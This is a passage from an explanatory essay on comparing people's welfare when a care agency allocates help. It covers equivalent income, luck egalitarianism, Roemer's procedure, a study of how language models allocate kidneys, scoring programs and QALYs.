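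The choice of reference doesn't matter if one person has the higher equivalent income at every level of health. If Ana earned €600 and would still pay €200 to be healthy, her equivalent income would be higher than Chloe's by either reference, at €400 to €350 or €600 to €450. Decancq and Nys (2018), in *Non-parametric well-being comparisons*, looked for such cases in a survey of 2,260 people in the United States. They could rank only about a fifth of all pairs this way, according to a review, *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (2026). For the other pairs, either the ranking depended on the reference or people's answers were too imprecise to tell.

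### Satisfaction and adaptation

The agency could avoid choosing a reference by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, but, as Pivato noted, their answers depend on what they have got used to. Suppose one client is healthy on €350 and another is ill on €330. They have identical preferences, and both would rather be healthy on €350. The ill client has got used to her illness and rates her life at 8 out of 10, while the healthy client had hoped for more and rates hers at 6. A program that helps the less satisfied client would then help the one whose situation both consider better. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert conclude that ranking people by happiness does not respect their preferences.

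Amartya Sen made a similar point about severe poverty. *Inequality, income, and well-being* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2013) quotes his description of a person who is hungry, ill and without shelter but has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". That person may be happy and still want food, treatment and a home.

These arguments concern what could happen, and available data support them only indirectly. Decancq and Neumann found in a 2010 German survey that life satisfaction was only weakly correlated with measures that combine income, health and employment. Adaptation could explain this, but so could differences in how people use the scale, or the many parts of life that the measures left out. Better evidence would come from patients who report high satisfaction but would still pay a lot to be healthy.

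Equivalent income corrects for adaptation only if people still want what they have learned to do without. If Ana came to accept her illness so fully that she would pay nothing for a cure, her equivalent income would rise from €300 to €500 even though her health and income had not changed.

### More of everything and still worse off

It seems obvious that a person with more money and better health than someone else is better off. This dominance principle conflicts with respect for preferences, as Brun and Tungodden showed in 2004 with an example that works as follows. Suppose we measure health from 0 to 100, and Ana and Ben's illness puts them at 50. Each point is worth €4 a week to Ana and 60 cents to Ben, which matches the €200 and €30 they would pay for full health. Now consider four claims:

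1. Ana with €500 and health of 50 is better off than Ben with €480 and health of 45, because she has more of both.
2. Ben is better off with €480 and health of 45 than with €360 and health of 95, because he prefers it.
3. Ben with €360 and health of 95 is better off than Ana with €350 and health of 90, because he has more of both.
4. Ana is better off with €350 and health of 90 than with €500 and health of 50, because she prefers it.

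Together, the claims imply that Ana is better off in the first situation than she is in that same situation, so at least one claim must be false.

Equivalent income is incompatible with the first claim. Ana's equivalent income is €300 and Ben's is €447, so she counts as worse off although she is richer and healthier. The defense is that health matters far more to her than to Ben, and by her own standards she is far from a good life. In *Behavioral fair social choice*, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2011) report that Brun and Tungodden moderately favor the opposite solution, which keeps dominance and gives up some respect for preferences.

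Equivalent income is the more consistent way to respect what people want, but it could be hard to explain to Ben. He is poorer and sicker than Ana, and the agency would have to tell him that she comes first because he minds his illness less.

### Transfers from rich to poor

Money-metric utility was fairly popular with applied economists in the 1980s. According to Decancq and colleagues, it lost favor partly because its reference seemed arbitrary and partly because Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson showed in 1988 that a planner who uses it with an ordinary prioritarian function will reject some transfers from richer people to poorer ones.

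The same thing can happen with equivalent income. Suppose Ana would give up 40 percent of any income to be healthy, and Chloe now earns €700. Moving €10 from Chloe to Ana lowers Chloe's equivalent income by €10 but raises Ana's by only €6. A planner who adds up the square roots of equivalent incomes would reject the transfer, because Chloe's square root falls by 0.19 and Ana's rises by only 0.17. Ana is both poorer and sicker than Chloe, yet she does not get the money because her illness makes it less useful to her. Sen objected to the same result in the case of the disabled person and the pleasure-wizard.

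Adding up equivalent incomes without giving priority to the worse off would reject the transfer by a wider margin. It also requires a common unit, which Caradonna and Raines showed people's money metrics may lack even when all are in euros. Adler and Decancq similarly argue that planners who use any such index for more than ranking people must be ready to defend the sizes of the differences it assigns.

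Stronger priority for the worse off would justify Ana's €10. But Adler and Decancq explain that only absolute priority, as in maximin, justifies every transfer from richer to poorer, and they describe three responses. Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that planners should not use money metrics to judge social welfare. Fleurbaey and Maniquet concluded that planners should combine them with maximin. Bosmans and colleagues questioned whether a good rule must justify every such transfer, since some move goods from a rich person who values them greatly to a poor person who hardly wants them.

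There is a formal argument for the second response. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert set out three conditions for ranking divisions of income and health:

1. If everyone prefers one division to another, it is better.
2. The ranking of two divisions depends only on which situations each person finds exactly as good as their own in each division.
3. Moving income from a richer person to a poorer one, without reversing their positions, never makes things worse if the two are equally healthy and either have the same preferences or are both in full health.

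The third condition is mild, since it requires approving only transfers that do not depend on how different people value health. Yet a planner who accepts all three conditions must follow maximin, which ranks a division as better whenever its lowest equivalent income is higher, however much everyone else loses.

That is a serious drawback, and it makes the third response attractive. Bosmans and colleagues are persuasive when one person gains less from a transfer because tastes differ, but less so about Ana, who gains less because she is ill. An agency that uses equivalent income with moderate priority should therefore check whether its rule gives sick clients less because they gain less from a transfer.

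### People who don't know what they would give up

The measure assumes that people have settled, well-informed preferences. If Ben would give up only €30 because he wrongly believes his illness will soon pass, his equivalent income is too high. Adler and Decancq would first correct preferences for misinformation and inconsistency, but they leave open exactly how. A little correction seems necessary, but the appeal to autonomy weakens as the planner corrects more.

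People may also have no definite preference. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert ask whether someone who has been disabled since birth can judge what they would give up for nearly perfect health. They suggest replacing the single equivalent income with a range. The lower end is the highest income at which the person clearly considers life in full health worse than their present life. The upper end is the lowest income at which they clearly consider it better.

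In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) measured such ranges for 2,050 Dutch adults. Each person made up to ten choices between their own life and one with perfect health and social relations but less money. The first offer was half their income, and each later offer was halfway between the limits set by their earlier answers. The survey took about eight minutes on average.

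The first offer to Ana would be €250 with full health. She would refuse it, so her equivalent income must be above €250. She would accept the next offer, €375, so her equivalent income must be below €375. The third offer would be €312.50. If she answers "don't know", the questions stop and her range remains €250 to €375.

Whether Ana is worst off then depends on how the agency scores the range. Burone and Decancq show that, under four conditions, the score must be

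(1 − α) × lower end + α × upper end

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the agency has to choose. At α = 0, Ana scores €250 and is the worst off of our original three. At α = 1 she scores €375 and is the best off. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert propose a safety principle that favors the lower end, because someone who might be very badly off should not lose priority for being unsure.

In the Dutch survey, 26 percent of people answered "don't know" at some point, and people in worse health were more likely to do so. The choice of α had large effects on who counted as worst off:

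| People in the bottom tenth | Scored at the lower end | Scored at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "don't know" | 65% | 20% |
| Average monthly income | €1,606 | €1,075 |

The average income in the whole sample was €1,798. Fewer than half of the people in the bottom tenth when ranked by the lower end were also there when ranked by the upper end. The cautious choice therefore gave priority largely to people who were unsure, and pushed out others who were clearly badly off.

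Burone and Decancq conclude that no choice of α is neutral. But an agency, unlike a survey, can send a nurse to talk through the choices when a person's range is wide, instead of turning the range straight into a low or high score. Few comparisons would need this, since the ranges did not overlap for 88 percent of pairs in the survey.

### What surveys have found

*Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* reviews the three main ways researchers have estimated equivalent income. The most direct is to ask people about their preferences. In a pilot study, Fleurbaey and colleagues questioned 542 people in the Marseille area about their health over the past year. People who would have preferred a lower income without their health problems said how much monthly spending they would have given up, using cards with amounts from €0 to more than €1,500.

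A fifth of the sample refused to answer or did not know how to. Of 435 respondents, 20 percent said they would not have accepted a lower income even to avoid their health problems. Some may have had minor health problems or no money to spare, while others may have rejected the idea of paying for health.

A later French survey of 2,413 people used similar cards and focused on people with high blood pressure. A third survey asked 1,857 people about ideal housing and an ideal job as well as perfect health. In an online study of 52 people, some were puzzled by the idea of spending less once they were healthy, because they expected better health to let them spend more.

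The second method infers what people would pay from how satisfied they are with their lives. In a simple version, researchers fit an equation such as

satisfaction = a + b × log(income) + c × health

to data that follow the same people over several years. The number a differs from person to person, to allow for people who always give high or low scores. Equivalent income is the income that, with full health H, would leave predicted satisfaction unchanged:

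y* = y × e^(−(c/b)(H − h))

The term a cancels out, so people don't count as better off just because they tend to give high scores. In a paper published in 2015, Decancq and co-authors applied this method to Russian household data from 1995 to 2003. They estimated how people traded off income against health, housing and late payment of wages, and found that preferences varied somewhat between social groups. The distribution of well-being differed depending on whether it was measured by income, life satisfaction or equivalent income.

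Suppose b is 0.5 and c is 0.005, and use natural logarithms. Being 50 points short of full health then reduces equivalent income to 61 percent of income, which gives Ana €303. This is close to her own answer. The same formula gives Ben €243, but his own answer was €370. The method estimates preferences for groups, so it cannot reflect that Ben minds his illness less than Ana minds hers.

The result also depends heavily on b. Being happier may help people earn more, and studies that corrected for this found that income had a considerably larger effect on satisfaction. If b were 1, Ana's equivalent income would be €389, and she would move from behind Chloe to ahead of her. The equation will also undervalue health if illness changes how people use the scale, because patients who adapt will report little loss of satisfaction. This might be why Mori and Sakamoto found relatively low values for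 health and education when they applied the method in a Delhi slum.

In the third method, people choose between descriptions of possible lives, and researchers infer the value of each feature from their choices. *Eliciting public preferences across health and wellbeing dimensions* (2024) used it in two online surveys of about 3,360 people each to produce values for the United Kingdom. Equivalent income varied by up to 10 percent with gender and with age, and by up to 16 percent over time. This method, too, usually gives the preferences of groups, because estimating one person's preferences would take a great many choices.

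*Eliciting preferences for well-being measurement*, by da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues, tested four of these methods on almost 2,000 French respondents, asking about health and social life, and found large differences between the methods' results. Estimates from satisfaction data are often much higher than those from direct questions.

Direct answers may also be wrong, because people don't have to pay the amount they state. In studies that compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay, mostly for environmental goods, the stated amount is typically about 1.4 times the actual one. If Ana overstated her €200 by that much, her true equivalent income would be €357 and she would no longer be worse off than Chloe. For health, the error may go the other way, since people's stated values for reducing the risk of death tend to be lower than those implied by their behavior.

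### What an allocator would need

The agency would need each person's income, a description of their health, and the amount they would give up to be healthy in order to rank its clients. It could find out that amount with a single question or a series of choices that takes eight minutes. The result is easy to explain and to check. Ana can see that her score of €300 comes from her own answer and that Chloe's score is €350.

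To decide how many hours to give each person, the agency also has to predict how care would change a client's equivalent income. If four hours of help a week would reduce what Ana would pay for full health from €200 to €140, those hours would raise her equivalent income from €300 to €360. The agency can't learn this from her answer about her present situation, so it would have to ask about each level of care it might offer or estimate the effect from other people's answers.

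The most serious practical problem is that clients could gain by exaggerating. If the agency helps whoever has the lowest equivalent income, Ben can claim he would pay €150 instead of €30. His score then falls from €370 to €250, below Ana's, and he never has to pay. Honest people can lose out too. If Ana refuses on principle to put a price on her health and the program records a zero, her score becomes €500 and she goes to the back of the queue.

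The agency could avoid both problems by using average values from an anonymous survey, much as health systems do when they count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Nobody could then lower their score by exaggerating how much they mind an illness. But people with the same income and health would always get the same score, even if one minded an illness much more than another, and the main advantage of equivalent income is that it can reflect that difference. A reasonable compromise would be to start from the averages and let a nurse adjust the figure when a client explains why an illness is unusually hard for them.

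So far, the measure has been used mostly in research and policy analysis. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* describes the applications as limited because they need so much data about preferences. Researchers have used the measure to study priorities in French health insurance and a pension program in Peru, and to compare simulated policies. *Beyond GDP and Life Expectancy* (Da Costa, 2025) uses it to compare countries by income and lifespan. These studies compare policies or populations, where individual errors can partly cancel out. But in a queue for care, an error of €60 in Ana's answer is enough to put Chloe ahead of her.

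## Holding people responsible for some of their choices

Ana's equivalent income is €300 whether she inherited her illness or brought it on by years of heavy drinking. But many people would say the agency owes more to someone who had bad luck than to someone who took a known risk and lost, even if both are now equally badly off.

Several theories of equality build on this idea. They hold that people should be compensated for inequalities that come from their circumstances, such as their family or their genes, but not necessarily for those that come from their own choices. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) attacked this view and named it luck egalitarianism. In a reply, Arneson (1999) describes its aim as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own.

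The usual way to decide which outcomes people are responsible for is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck. Knight (2013), in *Luck Egalitarianism*, explains that option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, and brute luck is how other risks turn out. Someone who buys shares that rise has good option luck, and someone hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. If everyone can buy flood insurance at a fair price, a person who declines it has gambled, and a flood is then bad option luck for them.

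An allocator can't avoid the question of responsibility by leaving it out of its rules. Decancq and colleagues point out that a planner who always wants to move welfare from the better off to the worse off doesn't hold the worse off responsible for their position. The choice of measure therefore matters, because an agency compensates clients for disappointed ambitions if it ranks them by life satisfaction but not if it ranks them by equivalent income.

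### Four versions of the view

Dworkin wanted to equalize resources rather than welfare. He imagined immigrants on a desert island who each get the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for the island's resources. As in the market with equal budgets described earlier, nobody ends up preferring another person's bundle. But nobody can auction good eyesight or musical talent, so Dworkin asked how much insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of lacking them.

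Suppose one person in 100 will become unable to walk. If people would pay £200 a year for insurance worth £20,000 a year without knowing who would need it, the state taxes everyone £200 a year and pays each disabled person £20,000. The state doesn't have to compare people's welfare, because each person weighs only their own money against their own risk, but it has to guess at choices that nobody has made. Anderson adds that people might not insure against a severe disability if it were rare enough, and someone born with it would then get nothing.

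Richard Arneson proposed equal opportunity for welfare, which he defined as preference satisfaction. On his view, everyone should at some point in life face options with equally good prospects. If Ben is worse than Ana at judging his options, through no fault of his own, he should have better ones to make up for it. If Ana then gambles away what she has, nobody owes her compensation. To apply this, a planner must compare how well different people could satisfy their preferences, the comparison Hausman thought nobody could make acceptably.

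Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, argues that both resources and welfare matter. Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens, needs very little to be happy, but Cohen thinks egalitarians would still give him a wheelchair. Cohen also describes a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards. The man lacks no physical ability, so a planner who equalizes only resources has no reason to buy him painkillers. Cohen therefore favors equal access to advantage, which includes resources, welfare and perhaps other things. He admits he has no systematic way to compare people's overall advantage, so an allocator would still need a common scale.

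According to Knight, the economist John Roemer thinks a society's democratically expressed opinions should determine what counts as choice and what counts as circumstance. A planner then groups people into types by their circumstances and judges each person's effort relative to others of the same type.

### Expensive tastes

The four versions lead to different allocations when some people need expensive things to be content. Dworkin's example is Louis, who needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Suppose Louis needs £200 a week to reach that level, Ben needs £100, and they have £300 between them. Equalizing their welfare would give Louis twice as much money as Ben, even though Louis deliberately trained himself to like such things.

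Dworkin and Cohen both refuse extra money to Louis, who chose to develop expensive tastes, but for different reasons. Dworkin thinks people should bear the cost of their tastes, while Cohen thinks they should bear the cost of tastes they chose to develop. Cohen contrasts Paul, who loves photography, with Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheaper. Paul can't help hating fishing, so Cohen would subsidize his photography. Dworkin would not. He makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, but it doesn't cover Paul, who wants to keep his love of photography and only wishes it cost less.

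Cohen's argument is most persuasive where a taste is close to a physical need. Some people need a lot of heating to be comfortable, and it would be harsh for a care agency to ignore this on the grounds that comfort is a matter of taste. The argument is less persuasive for photography. Someone who favors equalizing resources can reply, as Anderson explains, that a fair claim depends on both what the claimant gains and what others give up to meet it.

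Arneson, Dworkin and Cohen disagree about another of Cohen's cases. Suppose most people need £100 a week for an ordinary level of welfare, and Jude once needed only £50. Then he read Hemingway and cultivated a love of bullfights, and now he needs £80. Under Arneson's theory, he would get £50, because he could have kept his cheaper tastes. Under Dworkin's, he would get £100, the same as everyone else. Cohen sees no injustice in giving him £80, since he would then have fewer resources than others and no more welfare.

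According to Knight, Cohen later changed his mind and came to think that people can deserve compensation even for tastes they chose, provided they judge those tastes to be worth having, because it is unreasonable to expect people to act against their own judgment. Louis might then receive compensation for his taste for claret. For Roemer, compensation for a taste depends on whether society counts its causes, such as a person's upbringing, as circumstances.

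### Why compensation and reward conflict

A luck egalitarian planner has two tasks, which are to cancel the effects of circumstances and to leave the effects of choice alone. It is often impossible to do both, even with perfect information. To see why, suppose four workers each produce an output equal to their talent times their effort. Ana and Ben have a talent of 1, and Chloe and Dan have a talent of 3. Ana and Chloe make an effort of 1, and Ben and Dan make an effort of 3. They produce 1, 3, 3 and 9. The planner can move income between them and wants to satisfy two principles:

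1. Compensation: people who make the same effort should have the same income.
2. Reward: people with the same talent should get the same transfer, so that any difference in what they produce through effort stays with them.

At low effort, Ana produces 1 and Chloe produces 3, so compensation requires Ana's transfer to be higher than Chloe's by 2. At high effort, Ben produces 3 and Dan produces 9, so Ben's transfer must be higher than Dan's by 6. But reward requires the same transfer for Ana and Ben, and the same transfer for Chloe and Dan. The difference between Ana's and Chloe's transfers must therefore equal the difference between Ben's and Dan's, and it can't be both 2 and 6.

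The conflict arises because the same effort produces more when the worker is talented. If output were talent plus effort, the four would produce 2, 4, 4 and 6, and taking 1 from each talented worker and giving 1 to each of the others would satisfy both principles. But multiplying talent by effort is probably closer to many real cases. An hour of exercise after an operation, for instance, may do more for a strong patient than for a frail one.

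Economists including Walter Bossert and Marc Fleurbaey have studied two compromises. Under conditional equality, the planner picks a reference level of effort and sets transfers that would equalize incomes if everyone worked that hard. Under egalitarian equivalence, the planner picks a reference talent and gives each person what they would have produced with it, then adds or subtracts the same amount for everyone if the total doesn't balance.

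| | Output | Conditional equality, reference effort 1 | Conditional equality, reference effort 3 | Egalitarian equivalence, reference talent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (talent 1, effort 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben (talent 1, effort 3) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Chloe (talent 3, effort 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan (talent 3, effort 3) | 9 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Conditional equality satisfies reward but not compensation. If the reference effort is 1, Ben gets half as much as Dan, though he works as hard. If it is 3, Chloe gets nothing while Ana, who works no harder, gets 4. Egalitarian equivalence satisfies compensation, with incomes of 2, 6, 2 and 6. It violates reward, because Ben gets a transfer of 3 while Ana, who has the same talent, gets 1.

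The two compromises also require different data, because conditional equality bases transfers on people's talents and egalitarian equivalence bases incomes on their effort. A care agency can usually find out more about a client's circumstances than about her effort, which favors conditional equality in practice. But only egalitarian equivalence guarantees that nobody does worse because of a frail body, so an agency would need it if that were its main concern.

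### Roemer's procedure as an algorithm

Roemer's approach turns the distinction between circumstances and effort into a calculation:

1. List the circumstances for which people are not responsible.
2. Put people who share all these circumstances into one type.
3. Rank the people within each type by how much effort they make.
4. For each possible policy, compare people at the same rank in different types, and record the worst outcome at each rank.
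5. Choose the policy for which the average of these worst outcomes is highest.

If v(t, r) is the outcome for someone of type t at rank r, the planner maximizes the average, over all ranks, of the lowest v(t, r) among the types.

The ranking in step 3 is the distinctive part of Roemer's method. Suppose six of the agency's clients are recovering from hip operations. Three have someone at home who helps them exercise, and they do 4, 6 and 8 hours a week. The other three live alone and do 1, 2 and 5 hours. Roemer would treat the second group's lower hours as part of their circumstances. The client who lives alone and does 2 hours therefore counts as trying as hard as the client who has help and does 6, because each does the middle amount for their type.

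The agency can give everyone equal visits from a physiotherapist, give extra visits to clients who live alone, or buy those clients exercise equipment. The table shows how well each client would move afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100. Within each type, the scores are listed from the client who exercises least to the one who exercises most.

| Policy | Clients with help at home | Clients who live alone | Average of the worst outcomes at each rank |
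|---|---|---|---|
| Equal visits | 75, 85, 95 | 20, 30, 55 | 35 |
| Extra visits for those who live alone | 60, 70, 80 | 36, 42, 60 | 46 |
| Equipment for those who live alone | 60, 70, 80 | 24, 45, 75 | 48 |

Roemer's rule selects the equipment. Maximizing the sum would select equal visits, which give the highest average score across all six clients, 60. Maximin would select extra visits, which give the highest minimum score, 36. The equipment does little for the client who lives alone and hardly exercises, but Roemer's rule lets larger gains for the other two make up for this.

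The calculation still compares people, because it treats a score of 45 as the same achievement for every client and weighs points gained at one rank against points lost at another. It also doesn't require that greater effort lead to a better outcome. In the example of the four workers, incomes of 2, 6, 2 and 6 give the same average as an income of 4 for everyone. A planner who thinks harder work deserves more has to add that principle separately.

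Some clients could also object to their rank. Someone with help at home who exercises for 5 hours would rank near the bottom of her type, while someone who lives alone and exercises for 5 hours would rank at the top of his. This seems unfair if the first client's help is only a weekly phone call, but the category "help at home" is too broad to separate her from clients who get much more help.

In 2019, Hoda Heidari and colleagues applied similar ideas to machine learning, showing how to interpret several standard fairness tests as versions of equal opportunity. One of these tests, equality of odds, requires a program to select the same share of each group among people who would succeed, and likewise among people who would not. In this interpretation, group membership is the circumstance, and people's actual results stand in for what they are responsible for.

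This stand-in can hide a disadvantage. Suppose 100 clients with help at home and 100 who live alone apply for a rehabilitation course, which 60 of the first group and 30 of the second would finish. If a program selects 80 percent of the future finishers in each group and nobody else, it passes the test, with 48 clients from the first group and 24 from the second. But living alone may be why fewer of the second group would finish. If the program instead ranked clients within their own groups, as Roemer does, it might take the top 36 from each. The drawback is that at least six of the 36 who live alone would not finish.

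### When a model can predict effort

Roemer's procedure treats any difference that the listed circumstances don't explain as a difference in effort. Suppose the client who exercises for only an hour turns out to have chronic pain. If the agency adds pain to its list, she joins a new type, in which an hour may be the most that anyone manages. She would then count as one of the most hardworking clients instead of the least hardworking, even though her behavior hasn't changed.

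A model with enough data could repeat this for sleep, childhood, personality and hundreds of other factors. If it predicted everyone's hours perfectly, everyone in a type would exercise the same amount and their ranks would mean nothing. The worst outcome at every rank would then be the worst outcome overall, so Roemer's rule would become maximin. Arneson accepted a similar result for his own theory. Knight reports that Arneson wrote that the theory would amount to plain equality of welfare if hard determinism were true, that is, if earlier causes fixed everything people do and left no room for free choice.

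Accurate predictions of people's behavior don't prove that they lack control over it. A model might predict that Ben will do his exercises because his mother was a physiotherapist, and he may still deserve credit for doing them. The opposite mistake, treating whatever the model fails to explain as Ben's choice, is more dangerous for an agency with poor records. The unexplained part also includes measurement errors and unrecorded circumstances, so a client whose pain is missing from her file will look lazy.

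John Rawls doubted that a society could reward effort fairly, because people with natural advantages are more likely to try hard and nobody can tell how much of their effort comes from those advantages. Cohen replies that this is a poor reason to give effort no credit, since the right amount may be anywhere from none to full. He also finds it odd that Rawls holds people fully responsible for their expensive tastes, over which they may have no more control than over their effort.

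Dworkin would avoid the problem by using the distinction people draw between choice and circumstance in their own lives, whatever philosophers conclude about free will. Either this distinction or Roemer's public decision seems a better basis for a program than the accuracy of its predictions. The agency could publish a short list of circumstances and use a model only to estimate their effects. The list would include pain, because pain makes exercise harder, but the agency would not add a client's postcode just because doing so improved the forecast.

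### Anderson's objection

Anderson thinks luck egalitarians misunderstand the purpose of equality, and she begins with the people they would refuse to help. In one example, an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. On the strictest version of luck egalitarianism, which she takes from Eric Rakowski, paramedics who learn that he was at fault could justly leave him to die. If he survives but loses his sight, the post office could turn away his guide dog while admitting the dog of someone blind from birth.

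Sensible people can lose their claims too, such as a parent who drops an insurance policy to pay for food. On this view, someone who gives up paid work to look after a sick relative has chosen to be poor and so has no claim to support. Most luck egalitarians would prevent the worst results by making insurance compulsory, for people's own good. Anderson objects that this implies that citizens are too stupid to run their own lives.

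Anderson also objects that to separate bad luck from bad choices, officials would have to pry into how people live and judge how responsible they are. Even those who get help would have reason to feel insulted. She imagines a State Equality Board that writes to people to explain that their payments make up for their lack of talent or their ugliness. Christiano (1999) replied that luck egalitarians need not accept her description of their view. Anderson would instead guarantee all law-abiding citizens the conditions they need to live as free equals, whatever choices they have made, and leave them responsible for other goods.

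Cohen had already joked about an official from the Ministry of Equality who asks, "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?" He thought intrusion was a reason to limit how far a state pursues equality, but not evidence that the state should equalize something else. Arneson added that a planner who cares about welfare would count the distress an investigation causes against it. These are good replies for a theory of justice, but they are less help to a care agency, which might have to conclude that it should never ask about fault.

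Several luck egalitarians also reply that women who care for relatives often choose from poor options because of a sexist division of labor. They count this as bad brute luck, so they think these women deserve compensation.

The driver's case is harder. The usual solution is a floor below which nobody may fall, even through their own fault. Knight notes that this arguably gives up the core of luck egalitarianism, since the floor takes precedence whenever the two conflict. Kok-Chor Tan tries to avoid the conflict by applying luck egalitarianism only to what remains once everyone is above the floor. Shlomi Segall argues that luck egalitarians should object only to inequalities, so they have no complaint if a hospital restores the driver to the same level as everyone else. But this argument only permits the hospital to treat the driver, and most people think the hospital is obligated to treat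 him.

Arneson later proposed a more gradual approach, in which benefits count for more when they go to people who are worse off, but somewhat less if those people are responsible for their position. Suppose the agency uses the prioritarian function from earlier, with γ at 0.5, and reduces the weight of people at fault by a fifth. A driver at a welfare level of 1 who caused his own injury would have a weight of 0.8 instead of 1. He would still have priority over a blameless patient at a welfare level of 4, whose weight is 0.5.

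If an agency takes responsibility into account, the most defensible approach seems to be to meet everyone's urgent needs regardless of their past choices, and to reduce other help at most slightly for people whose choices contributed to their need. The agency would seldom know enough to justify a larger reduction. But a guarantee to meet urgent needs can't determine who gets a kidney when two patients will die without a transplant and only one kidney is available.

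### How language models treat patients at fault

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, put cases of this kind to 12 language models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. They compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study. In one set of cases, Patient A gets the kidney because Patient B smoked, drank heavily, abused drugs or ate badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated Patient B's responsibility for this behavior at 4.43 on average, and humans rated it at 4.42. The models gave slightly lower ratings than humans for Patient B's responsibility for the kidney failure (3.76 against 3.94) and for not getting the kidney (3.37 against 3.56).

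In a second set, the models and the humans decided who should get the kidney. Patient B had now given up the harmful behavior, was unlikely to relapse, and could expect to live as long as Patient A. Humans chose Patient A 67.6 percent of the time, Patient B 3.2 percent, and a random draw the rest of the time. The models chose a random draw 82.6 percent of the time. They chose Patient A 9.4 percent of the time with reasoning and 24.7 percent without it.

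The close match on responsibility comes from the first set of cases. In the second, the models rated Patient B's responsibility for the behavior at 5.38 out of 7, below the human average of 5.95, because in some versions Patient B could not easily have known the risk. The models' rating fell from 6.38 when Patient B knew the risk to 3.87 when neither Patient B nor most of the community did, while the human rating barely changed. Lower judgments of responsibility explain part, but not most, of the difference in who got the kidney, since the models chose Patient A only 24.2 percent of the time even when Patient B knew the risk.

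The models also rated deciding based on Patient B's behavior as more unfair than humans did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for humans). Hosseini and colleagues examined five models' explanations for their choices. When models rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose a random draw, 97 percent of their explanations acknowledged that responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This figure is approximate because it comes from a keyword search.

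The models' answers are consistent. Their judgments of responsibility depend on whether Patient B could have known better, much as Cohen's and Arneson's would. Their kidney allocations are closer to Anderson's view, on which smokers can be responsible for smoking without having a weaker claim to treatment. The human majority view does not show that the models are wrong, since people's views on such cases can be unsettled. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation, and four changed their opinions during the conversation.

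The preference for a random draw also depends on the model and on how the questions are asked. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83 to 64 percent. GPT-5.4 mini gave the kidney to Patient B about a fifth of the time, far more often than humans did. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A and never chose at random. A hospital that replaced one model with another could therefore switch from a lottery to a rule against smokers without anyone deciding to.

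## Comparisons built into scoring and targeting programs

Long before language models, hospitals and benefits offices used simpler programs to decide whom to help first. These programs score each person and select those with the highest scores. Their comparisons depend on the target variable, which is the quantity they predict, and the cut-off, which is the score above which people get help.

Suppose a care agency uses a program to predict each client's chance of going into hospital this year and sends a nurse to everyone above 30 percent. Ana's chance is 31 percent, and a nurse would lower it to 29. Ben's is 29 percent, and a nurse would lower it to 9. Only Ana gets a nurse. If avoiding hospital is all that matters, the program's rule implies that a stay avoided by Ana is worth at least ten avoided by Ben, because it puts a 2-point reduction for her ahead of a 20-point reduction for him.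 Nobody at the agency chose that ratio. It results from selecting clients by their risk instead of by how much a nurse would reduce it, and from setting the cutoff at 30 percent.

A program that predicts the wrong variable can do harm even if every prediction is accurate. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used US program that ranked patients for extra care by their predicted medical costs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the cut-off. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 18 to 47 percent.

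A designer who only wants accurate predictions also compares welfare across people. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that maximizing average accuracy amounts to maximizing a sum in which a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone. They imagine a school that trains a model to pick the students whom extra teaching would get through a final exam. The model helps the school maximize the number of passes, but it doesn't account for how much passing would matter to each student.

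### Quality-adjusted life years

Health systems have the most explicit unit for such comparisons, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). It is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health in that year, where full health counts as 1 and death as 0. The weights usually come from surveys of the public. If people consider 10 years with a certain disability as good as 6 years in full health, each year with the disability counts as 0.6.

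This resembles the zero-one rule, with death and full health as the fixed points for everyone, so it assumes that a year in full health is worth the same to each person.

Suppose Ana has that disability and Ben is in full health, and each will die without treatment that would give them 10 more years. Treating Ben produces 10 QALYs and treating Ana produces 6, so a program that ranks patients by QALYs gained puts Ben first. Treatment would have to give Ana almost 17 more years to match Ben's 10 QALYs. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because Ana already has the misfortune of a disability, which then lowers her priority for lifesaving treatment.

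A defender of QALYs can reply that Ana's 10 years contain less health. But Sen objected to the same reasoning in his case of the disabled person and the pleasure-wizard. The weight of 0.6 is also open to dispute. Disabled people often rate their own lives higher than the public expects, either because they know more about those lives or because they have adapted.

The main alternative gives every added year the same value, whoever lives it. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US organization that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, reports a measure of this kind alongside QALYs. That measure still adjusts for quality in the years a patient would have lived anyway. The table uses a simplified version in which each added year counts as 1.

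| Treatment | QALYs | Equal value for added years |
|---|---|---|
| Ben lives 10 more years in full health | 10 | 10 |
| Ana lives 10 more years with her disability | 6 | 10 |
| Ana lives 10 more years and the treatment also cures her disability | 10 | 10 |
| Ana lives no longer, but is free of her disability for 10 years | 4 | 4 |

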